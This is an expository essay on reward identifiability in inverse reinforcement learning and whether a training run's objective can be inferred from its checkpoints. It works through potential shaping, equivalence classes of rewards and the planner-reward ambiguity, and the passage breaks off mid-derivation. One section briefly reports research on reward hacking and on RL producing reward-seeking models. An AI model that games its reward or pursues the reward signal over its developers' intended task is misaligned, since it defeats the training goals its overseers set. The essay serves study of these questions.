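# Can a training process's objective be inferred from its updates? Lessons from reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

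## Inferring goals from behaviour, and how training changes a model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The observer looks for a reward function (a rule that gives each possible event a number) that would explain the behaviour. A similar problem arises with training, which changes a model in many small steps. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Can someone who has the checkpoints of a training run, but no record of its objective, work out what the run was optimising?

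A model's checkpoint can rule out some accounts of how it was trained but provide no evidence about others. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a published checkpoint of a model that predicts how a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D, will move. No released file shows which data trained it. The auditors trained their own model on eight recorded episodes and held back two. As expected, its error was lower on the eight (0.075) than on the two (0.12). The released checkpoint had nearly the same error on both sets, 0.083 and 0.085, so the errors didn't indicate which episodes it had trained on. The checkpoint also stores a value that governs the variance of its predictions and shrinks at a steady rate during training. Starting from the released settings, a run would need at least 45,737 iterations to reach the stored value, but the original paper describes 2,500. Its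 first author says that several revisions separate the release from the setup that trained the checkpoint, and the auditors treat the mismatch as a gap in documentation, not as an inconsistency.

The auditors were missing data and settings. Inferring a missing objective is harder, and IRL is the natural place to look for help because its researchers have proved theorems on how much an observer can learn about an agent's goals from its behaviour. It is not obvious whether those theorems also limit someone who watches a training run. Answering that requires some terms from both IRL and model training.

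### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition dynamics P(s' | s, a) that give the probability of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s') for each such step, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the way:

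G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The value V(s) of a state s under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from s onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy, so it is the average of R(s, a, s') + γV(s') over the possible next states s'. An optimal policy maximises expected return.

In a toy example, a robot is in either a hall or a kitchen, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. It earns 1 for each step that ends in the kitchen and 0 otherwise, with discount factor γ = 0.9. The best policy is to leave the hall and remain in the kitchen. Under this policy, both rooms have value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, because even from the hall the first step ends in the kitchen. In the hall, moving at once has action value 10, while staying for one step first has action value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

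Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from a policy, the reverse of reinforcement learning. The idea predates the term. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount that the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost function could be recovered from optimal policies. Russell's abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) brought the question into machine learning. Cao and colleagues credit it with the observation that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

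Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its standard form, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They had two uses in mind, teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what reward function a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. The second use is closer to inferring a training process's objective.

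Their central difficulty was what they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including whichever one the observer happened to see. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out the condition that Ng and Russell proved. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, write it as a vector R, and let a₁ be the action that the agent takes in every state (relabelling the actions makes this possible). The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

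(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, and (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R is the list of state values V. The inequality means that, from every state, the observed action leads to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. When R = 0, it becomes 0 ≥ 0, so it holds whatever the observed action is.

One could require the observed policy to be the *only* optimal one. This stricter test excludes the zero reward but little else. If some R passes, so does R divided by a million, so acceptable rewards can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an online summary of the paper, reports that Ng and Russell had already pointed out this gap. They used heuristics to choose the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin, with a preference for small and simple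 rewards. This gives an answer, but one that depends partly on the heuristics.

### What more data can and cannot settle

A shortage of data is only one of two different reasons why an observer might fail to recover a reward.

An observer who has seen the robot in the hall ten times, and has seen it move every time, cannot be sure that it always moves. A robot that stays put 5% of the time would produce the same record with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ten thousand observations would settle whether it does. Cao and colleagues make the point generally with a simple estimator, which divides the number of times the agent takes action a in state s by the number of visits to s. If the agent keeps visiting every state, this fraction converges to the true π(a | s). An observer can estimate the transition dynamics from observed transitions in the same way.

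Now suppose the observer knows the policy perfectly. A reward of 1 for ending a step in the kitchen explains it, but so does a penalty of 1 for ending a step in the hall, with no reward for the kitchen. Under the penalty, leaving the hall has action value 0 and staying has −1, the same gap as before. Watching the robot for longer would therefore not show whether the kitchen is good or the hall is bad.

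A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind, under stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) formalises this by treating the data source as a function f, where f(R) is everything an observer would see, with unlimited data, if the true reward were R. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Rewards with the same value of f form an equivalence class, and the observer can learn which class the true reward belongs to but not which member it is. Full identification requires every class to have a single member. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) frames the question as whether the map from rewards to policies can be inverted. Economists face the same question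 when they estimate preferences from people's choices.

Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that two rewards that lead to the same policy give the data exactly the same distribution, so no estimator that uses only those data can separate them. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) makes the same point for settings with several agents, where an observer sometimes cannot tell whether the players are cooperating or competing.

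The function f depends on an assumed rule for how rewards produce behaviour, called a behavioural model. "The agent acts optimally" is only one candidate, and changing the model also changes the equivalence classes. Potential shaping, a way of changing the reward at each step without changing which policies are optimal, accounts for a large part of the classes in the standard cases.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues stress that it is harmless when every candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended use. Someone building a second robot for the same two rooms can use either explanation. But if there is also a garden, which carries no reward or penalty under either explanation, the kitchen reward still keeps the robot in the kitchen, while the hall penalty leaves it indifferent between kitchen and garden. Cao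 and colleagues give this as the reason to want the reward and not just the policy, since an observer who has only the policy can imitate the agent where it has been but cannot predict what it will do when the environment changes.

### How training moves a model

A model's parameters are the numbers that fix its behaviour; a large language model has billions of them. Write them all as one long vector θ. A loss L(θ) is a function that gives each setting of the parameters a score, with lower being better. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way:

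θ_next = θ − α∇L(θ),

where the step size α, also called the learning rate, sets how far to go. With a single parameter, the loss (θ − 3)² and α = 0.1, a run that starts at 0 goes to 0.6, then to 1.08, and creeps on towards 3.

An update rule computes the next parameters from the current parameters and a loss or reward. Gradient descent is one such rule. Many rules used in practice also keep a running memory of past gradients, which then has to count as part of "the current parameters". Each step normally uses a random batch of data, so the actual update varies around an average.

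Once the loss and the update rule are fixed, every possible θ has an update, and the function that gives it is called the update field. For plain gradient descent the field is −α∇L(θ). In the example it is −0.2(θ − 3), which is 0.6 at θ = 0 and −0.4 at θ = 5. A training run reveals the field only at the points it visits. The checkpoints 0, 0.6 and 1.08 don't directly show what the update would have been at θ = 5, and with billions of parameters a single run leaves almost all of the space unvisited.

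In RL the parameters determine the policy, written π_θ, and the quantity to improve is the expected return J(θ). Policy-gradient methods climb J, which is the same as descending the loss −J. The formula is easiest to see when an episode is a single action. Then J(θ) is the sum over actions of π_θ(a)R(a), and because ∇π = π∇log π,

∇J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) R(a) ∇log π_θ(a).

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so a program can estimate it by letting the model act and scoring the results, without a formula for R. Subtracting the average reward from R(a) leaves the gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so the extra term is zero. The resulting update makes better-than-average actions more likely and the others less likely. For longer episodes, the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s) replaces the reward minus its average.

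As the step size shrinks towards zero, the training steps approach a smooth path that follows the update field. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses this limit to connect RL with evolutionary biology. For certain learning rules, the path follows the replicator equation, which describes how types in a population spread when they do better than average. A converged training run corresponds to a point where the update field is zero.

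Researchers call this kind of movement "dynamics", but the word has two meanings. In an MDP, the dynamics are the transition probabilities, a property of the environment, and in the IRL literature "known dynamics" means that the observer knows P(s' | s, a). *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "parameter dynamics" for the course of θ during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is also about training, specifically why some traits of a model become more common as RL proceeds. An RL run has both kinds of dynamics, so "transition dynamics" will mean the environment's probabilities and "learning dynamics" the course of the parameters.

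### Loss, reward and goals

"What was this run optimising?" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily.

A training process's objective can mean its loss, which is a function of the model's parameters. Every run that descends the gradient of a fixed function has a loss, including runs with no environment or reward, such as training a model to predict the next word of a text.

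The question can be about the reward R, which is a function of what happens in an environment. J depends on R, but also on the transition dynamics, the discount, the starting states and how parameters produce actions. An observer who infers J from the updates must therefore still infer R from J, and information can be lost at either step.

These two are easy to confuse in practitioners' logs. The number that a program prints as the "policy loss" often comes from an expression built only to have the right gradient, and its value isn't close to −J. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models with RL, describes how this misleads people. In a common method, the model answers each question several times, and each answer's advantage is based on how it scores against the rest of its group. If the answers within every group all score the same, every advantage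 is zero and so is the policy loss, even on a step where the model got everything wrong. The same source also warns of reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the model gets worse at what its developers wanted. Neither function need match the developers' intention.

Finally, the question can be about the goals of the trained model, if it has any. Knowing the reward function only partly answers this question. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small tabular policy several times with the same reward function and tracked a trait that did not affect the reward. The runs differed only in how common the trait was at the start and how it correlated with the rewarded quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

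Researchers also disagree about whether RL produces reward seekers, models that come to care more about whatever hands out their reward than about the intended task. *Physics of RL* offers a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward seeking more likely. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for reward seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce their effect on Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its RL stage, but the effect did not appear. Running the test did not require inferring the reward, and knowing the reward would not have been enough to predict the result.

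The limits proved in IRL concern rewards, and the question about a training run concerns its loss and, if it has one, its reward. The finished model's goals, if it can be said to have any, are a separate matter. Evidence about the training objective should not be treated as evidence about the model's goals, or vice versa.

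## Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

The kitchen reward and the hall penalty are two of many rewards that explain the robot's behaviour equally well. For several kinds of data, researchers have worked out exactly which rewards belong to this set and which experiments would narrow it. An observer of a training run needs to know both, because better experiments can resolve only some of the ambiguities.

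### Why potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged

Potential shaping starts from any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. It changes the reward for a step from s to s' into

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to the reward for each step, and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999, and designers use it to speed up learning.

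The proof adds up the extra terms along one trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first n steps the new return is

G' = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. The sum telescopes, leaving only its two ends:

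G' = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If there are finitely many states, Φ is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, and G' = G − Φ(s₀) over an infinite trajectory. For tasks that end, Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero at terminal states, which removes the γⁿΦ(sₙ) term there too.

The correction −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the trajectory starts. Averaging over the trajectories that a policy produces from a state s gives V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Fixing the first action as well gives Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Within any one state, all the action values shift by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same, and so does the best action.

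A world with two states, A and B, shows how different two such rewards can look. In either state the agent can stay or move to the other one, and γ = 0.9. The original reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. Take Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
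| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |

The original reward is 1 for each step spent staying in B. The shaped reward is 9 for moving from A to B, −10 for leaving B and 0 for staying there. Under both, the best policy is to go to B and stay. With the original reward, V(B) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and V(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving B has action value 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 1.9 less than staying. With the shaped reward, V'(B) = 0 and V'(A) = 9. Leaving B has action value −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9, which is again 1.9 less than staying.

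The kitchen reward and the hall penalty are related in the same way. The penalty version gives exactly 1 less on every step, which is the effect of a constant potential of 10, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. When the task never ends, as here, adding a constant to the reward is always potential shaping. When the agent's actions affect how soon the task ends, adding a constant may not be potential shaping, because it also changes how much a longer run is worth compared with a shorter one.

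An agent's mistakes do not reveal which reward it has either. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Shaping multiplies the exponentials for all actions in s by the same factor, exp(−βΦ(s)), which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. With β = 1 and a gap of 1.9 between the Q-values of staying in B and leaving it, the agent leaves on about 13% of its visits under either reward.

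An entropy-regularised agent maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by 1/β, for keeping its choices random. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that shaping the reward also shifts this agent's values by −Φ and leaves its optimal policy unchanged. The bonus depends on the policy, not the reward, so the extra terms telescope as before.

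Potential shaping is special because it preserves optimal policies whatever the transition dynamics are. Adamczyk and colleagues also describe it as the only change to a reward that preserves optimal policies, but Cao and colleagues point out that this is too strong for a single environment. Raising the reward for staying in B from 1 to 2 keeps the best policy, yet no choice of Φ produces that change.

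### What each kind of data leaves open

An observer who sees only which actions are optimal learns nothing about how much better they are. Skalse and colleagues give the exact class. A new reward R' has the same optimal actions as R when there is some function Ψ of states such that, for every state and action,

E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and no others. Here E averages over the next state, and Ψ becomes the value function of the new reward. Setting Ψ to zero in the two-state world gives rewards that pay 0 for going to B and staying there, and any negative amounts for the other two steps. A fine of 0.01 for leaving B fits as well as a fine of a million.

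This class excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every action would be equally good under it. This assumes that the agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions, so any action it never takes must be worse. If the agent instead broke ties in a fixed way, the class would include the zero reward.

Mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on how much value the agent loses by making them. If β is known, a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy determines the gap in value between any two actions in a state. This removes the ambiguity from positive scaling, which multiplies the whole reward by a positive number. Doubling the reward in the two-state world does not change the optimal policy, but it widens the gap in B from 1.9 to 3.8, and the agent then leaves on about 2% of visits instead of 13%. Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly two sources of ambiguity remain,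 potential shaping and what they call S'-redistribution. The same two remain for entropy-regularised policies.

Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward fixed. Suppose attempts to leave B fail half the time. A reward of 0 for every attempt has the same average as a reward of 100 for each success and −100 for each failure. An agent that chooses actions by their average reward behaves identically under both. Redistribution also allows any reward on transitions that never happen.

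Other kinds of data score trajectories directly, without relying on the agent's choices. Suppose the observer sees the numerical return of every complete trajectory. The observer could then detect redistribution, since successes and failures would have different returns. Shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), so it stays hidden only if Φ is zero at every starting state. This condition holds in the two-state world if every run starts in A, where Φ is zero. Moving to B and staying there then has a return of 9 under both rewards. That return is the sum 0.9 + 0.81 + … under the original reward and the arrival bonus under the shaped one.

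Developers often collect preferences between trajectories by showing people two pieces of behaviour and asking which is better. These comparisons depend on differences in return, so adding the same amount to every trajectory's return doesn't change them. Φ can therefore take any value at the starting states, as long as it is the same at all of them.

The table summarises Skalse and colleagues' results for a known, fixed environment. "Noisy" comparisons contain Boltzmann-style errors with known β, and a fragment is any finite piece of a trajectory.

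| Unlimited data of this kind | What can still vary in the reward |
| --- | --- |
| Returns of fragments, or noisy comparisons between them | Only transitions that cannot happen |
| Returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 at all starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ equal at all starting states; unreachable transitions |
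| Exact preferences between gambles over complete trajectories | The same, and positive scaling |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy | Any shaping; redistribution over next states |
| All optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Fragments do so well because a single step counts as a fragment. Comparing "move from A to B" with an empty fragment shows whether arriving in B is worth 0 or 9. Noisy comparisons also reveal more than exact ones, because their error rate depends on the size of the difference in reward, while exact comparisons give only an order. Knowing that outcome x beats y and y beats z does not show whether a coin flip between x and z is better than y for certain, and an agent in an uncertain environment constantly faces that sort of choice. Skalse and colleagues find that exact comparisons of fragments can therefore be too weak even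 for computing an optimal policy, although most of the other types of data are sufficient.

Action values and the returns of complete trajectories together determine the reward of every reachable transition. Action values (the function Q for a given policy, if an observer could see it) leave redistribution open but exclude shaping, which would shift them by −Φ(s). The returns rule out redistribution, since any change to the reward that leaves them unchanged must be shaping, at least on the transitions the agent can reach. If such a change also leaves the action values unchanged, it must average to zero for every action, so Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s')]. The largest |Φ| among the reachable states is then at most γ times itself, so it must be zero.

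*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on this classification and explains how it differs from earlier work. Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues let it depend on the state and action. Redistribution appears only when the reward can also depend on the next state. This difference determines how much an observer gains from a second environment.

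### Any value function fits

Cao and colleagues describe the same ambiguity from another direction. An entropy-regularised agent's policy satisfies

(1/β) log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Write the reward as f(s, a), a function of state and action. Then Q(s, a) is f(s, a) + γE[V(s')], and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

The observer knows π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that *any* function v of states can take the place of V. For each v, the formula gives exactly one reward, and an agent with that reward has v as its value function and the observed π as its optimal policy. We can check this by substituting the formula into the definition of Q, which gives Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). Exponentiating βQ and normalising over actions then returns π.

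Counting the unknowns makes the result less surprising. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. In the two-state world, there are four rewards and two observed probabilities, and the two remaining unknowns are the potentials of A and B.

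The choice v = 0 gives f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s). Every state then has the same value, so the future doesn't affect the agent's choices. An agent that leaves B 13% of the time gets log 0.13 ≈ −2.04 for leaving and log 0.87 ≈ −0.14 for staying, again a gap of 1.9. So every such policy can be explained by assuming that the agent considers only the immediate reward of each action, however far-sighted it actually is. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods make this assumption without stating it.

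They also tried to recover a reward numerically in a random environment with ten states and five actions. They gave the fitting procedure the exact policy and transition dynamics, so errors could not come from a lack of data. From six random starting points, the procedure found incorrect rewards whose optimal policies matched the true policy to within roughly 0.0001.

Economists had reached the same result earlier. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent maximises its payoff exactly, but part of the payoff is a random shock that only the agent sees. Kang proves that, with a standard distribution for the shocks, these models and entropy-regularised IRL give the same policies and the same distribution of data. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that payoffs that produce the same choice probabilities can differ only by a potential.

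The economists' usual remedy is to declare the payoff of one action in each state, the anchor action. In a model like Rust's, of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor could be replacement. Setting the anchor's payoff to zero and β to 1, the formula for the anchor action a₀ becomes

V(s) = γE[V(s') | s, a₀] − log π(a₀ | s).

Only V is unknown, and the equation has a single solution. All the other rewards follow from it.

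The method recovers the agent's actual reward only if the declared payoff is right. Suppose an economist studying the two-state world declares that staying in A and leaving B both have a payoff of zero. The method then returns the original reward. It would return the same answer if the agent were responding to the shaped reward, in which leaving B has a payoff of −10, because the two rewards produce identical behaviour. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, since it picks one member of the class without narrowing the behaviour the model can explain. An observer who wants the agent's actual reward therefore needs independent evidence for the anchor.

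*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends these results beyond small tables of states to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards lead an entropy-regularised agent to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes on events of probability zero. The paper also covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For these rewards, the combinations of weights that the observer cannot learn are exactly the directions in which the Fisher information is zero. (Fisher information measures how sharply the data's probability responds to a change in the weights.) Those directions are the same whatever the true weights are, so a researcher can calculate which combinations cannot be learned.

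### What narrows the class

The ambiguity arises because behaviour reflects immediate reward and future value together, so it helps to observe behaviour for the same reward under a different discount factor. In the two-state world, if both reward tables stay fixed while γ varies, staying in B beats leaving by 1 + γ under the original reward and by 10 − 9γ under the shaped one. These are equal only at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 the gaps are 1.5 and 5.5, so with β = 1 the agent leaves B on about 18% of visits under the original reward and 0.4% under the shaped one. A few dozen visits would usually be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

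Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take two entropy-regularised agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition dynamics, all of them known to the observer. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward with its own unknown value function, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. If the environments differ enough, the resulting equations determine the reward up to an added constant. The exact condition, which they call value-distinguishing, concerns functions w and w̃ of states, with tildes marking the second agent's quantities. If

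w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for all s and a,

then at least one of w and w̃ must be constant. In other words, no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, is potential shaping for both agents at once.

For the two-state world with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, the check is short. Suppose Φ at 0.9 and Φ̃ at 0.5 make the same change to the reward. For staying in A, this requires −0.1Φ(A) = −0.5Φ̃(A), so Φ̃(A) = 0.2Φ(A), and staying in B gives Φ̃(B) = 0.2Φ(B). For moving from A to B, it requires

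0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 0.5Φ̃(B) − Φ̃(A) = 0.1Φ(B) − 0.2Φ(A),

and so Φ(A) = Φ(B). Only a constant potential survives.

The numerical experiment gave the same result. When Cao and colleagues added a second policy, computed with a discount factor of 0.25 alongside the first at 0.95, the procedure consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with some numerical error. But the theorem assumes exact policies, and they warn that the equations can be badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 satisfy the theorem, as 0.9 and 0.5 do, but at 0.89 the gaps in B are 1.89 and 1.99, so the agent leaves on 13.1% or 12.0% of visits, and telling these rates apart takes thousands of visits.

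The observer can tell the two reward tables apart here only because the agent makes mistakes. Going to B and staying there is the best policy for both tables at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so an agent that never made mistakes would behave the same way in every case. Observing such an agent in different environments can still help. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin, Jiang and Singh showing that an observer who chooses the environments well can recover a state-only reward up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

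A deadline can help distinguish rewards, as a second discount factor can. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied entropy-regularised agents with deterministic transitions, a fixed number of steps and a reward that does not change over time. As the deadline approaches, future rewards count for less. On the last step in the two-state world, staying in B earns 1 more than leaving under the original reward and 10 more under the shaped one.

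Whether this is enough depends on how the states connect. Cao and colleagues, who extend the result to random transitions, prove that the agent must be able to reach every state at one common time. If the environment forces it to alternate between two groups of states, an observer can add c to every reward in one group and subtract c/γ from every reward in the other without affecting behaviour. Loops whose lengths have no common factor greater than one prevent this forced alternation. In the two-state world, the agent can stay put, which is a loop of length one, and a deadline of two steps is enough. The reward must also be the same at every step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let it vary with time, which allows the potential to vary too and fall to zero at the deadline. This restores the whole ambiguity.

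Another way to narrow the class is to assume that the reward depends only on the current state. Data can refute this assumption. With a state-only reward in the two-state world, moving to B and staying in A earn the same immediate reward, so the gap between the two actions is γ(V(B) − V(A)). In B, the gap between staying and leaving must be the same. The agent in the example has gaps of 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B, so no state-only reward explains its behaviour.

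When a state-only reward fits, the gaps give the differences in value between states, which determine the reward up to a constant. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues require a chain of links to connect all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from some common state. Adversarial IRL, a method from Fu and colleagues, is designed to learn the split between reward and potential directly. Kang shows that its guarantee holds only if the reward is state-only, transitions are deterministic, a similar connection condition is met and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any one of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

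### When the reward depends on the next state

The theorem about two environments is easy to apply too broadly. It assumes that the reward is a function f(s, a) of state and action, and that this function stays the same when the transition dynamics change. Ng, Harada and Russell defined potential shaping for rewards that also depend on the next state.

Suppose that B becomes slippery, so that half the attempts to leave it fail, while γ stays at 0.9. Under the original reward, an attempt to leave now has action value 0.9 × (½ × 9 + ½ × 10) = 8.55, and staying is better by 1.45. The −10 in the shaped reward can be read in two ways. If it is a penalty for *trying* to leave, the agent receives it even when it slips, so an attempt is worth −10 + 0.9 × ½ × 9 = −5.95, and staying is better by 5.95. Making B slippery therefore distinguishes the two rewards, as the theorem implies.

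If the −10 instead applies only to a step that *ends* in A, a failed attempt ends in B and its shaping term is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The shaping term for an attempt then averages −5.5, so an attempt is worth −5.5 + 4.05 = −1.45, and staying is better by 1.45, as it is under the original reward. No other change to the floor would distinguish the two rewards either, because the telescoping proof doesn't use the transition probabilities. Shaping on (s, a, s') therefore preserves optimal behaviour under any transition dynamics, as long as γ stays the same.

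The theorem still holds, but it does not apply here because it requires the two agents to share a reward function f(s, a). Cao and colleagues note that in a single environment an observer can replace R(s, a, s') with its average over next states, f(s, a), and lose nothing. But that average depends on the transition probabilities, so when they change, the two agents no longer share f(s, a).

By contrast, a second discount factor never exposes redistribution, because the averages stay the same, but new transition dynamics can. If attempts to leave B succeed 51% of the time instead of 50%, a reward of x for success and −x for failure averages 0.02x instead of zero. The old data allowed any x, so this average can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition dynamics differ between two environments, even slightly, a reward that fits all the behaviour in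 the first can have any average in the second. A reward learned in a simulator may therefore be badly wrong in the world, but an observer who can watch the agent in both can rule out more rewards. For rewards that depend on the next state, removing both ambiguities requires varying the discount factor as well as the transition dynamics.

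## What must be assumed about the agent's rationality

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions and has had to infer only the reward. Nobody knows this rule for people. An observer who must infer both the rule and the reward from behaviour faces much more ambiguity than potential shaping creates.

### Every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule a planner. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. A training run splits in a similar way, into a loss and an update rule. They assume the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so observing the agent for longer would provide no new information.

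Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. To prove it, choose the planner that returns that policy whatever the reward is. So without some restriction on planners, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

Take the two-state world again, where staying in B earns 1 and every other step earns 0, and suppose the agent always goes to B and stays there. All of these pairs are compatible with its behaviour:

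| Planner | Reward (0 for all other steps) |
| --- | --- |
| Maximises return | 1 for staying in B |
| Minimises return | −1 for staying in B |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving from A to B, 1 for staying in B |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving from A to B, −1 for staying in B |
| Goes to B and stays there, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

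Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate, because anyone who knows the policy can write them down without learning anything about the agent. The greedy planner is paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, so on this account the agent is perfectly rational. The anti-greedy planner with the negated reward gives the same behaviour because the two minus signs cancel. If −p means "apply p to the negated reward", then −p(−R) = p(R). The indifferent planner is paired with a reward of zero, so the agent wants nothing and just acts this way.

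New environments can expose potential shaping, but they can't distinguish the pair (p, R) from (−p, −R). If one pair predicts an agent's behaviour in every environment, so does the other, even though R and −R represent opposite preferences.

Acting on the wrong reward can lead to high regret, which is the best possible return minus the policy's own return. In the two-state world, returns under R starting from A range from 0 to 9, so a policy that earns 7 has a regret of 2. Under −R, the best return is 0 and the same policy earns −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to the range, which is 9 here. Therefore, if a helper cannot tell R from −R, no policy guarantees a regret below half the range.

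In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected that this part of the paper was therefore not new, and recommended more emphasis on the result about simplicity.

### The argument from simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when many explanations fit, preferring the simplest does not lead to the intended pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of what someone wants and where they go wrong. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

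The argument starts from the fact that a policy π is hardly more complex than any pair of planner p and reward R that produces it, because a program that outputs p and R needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to output π.

Each degenerate pair is hardly more complex than the policy. A program can build the indifferent pair by wrapping the policy in an instruction to ignore the reward and setting the reward to zero. For the greedy pair, it defines a reward of 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, then adds a short loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to the greedy pair.

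A program can therefore start from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, compute the policy and build a degenerate pair from it. This gives

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c,

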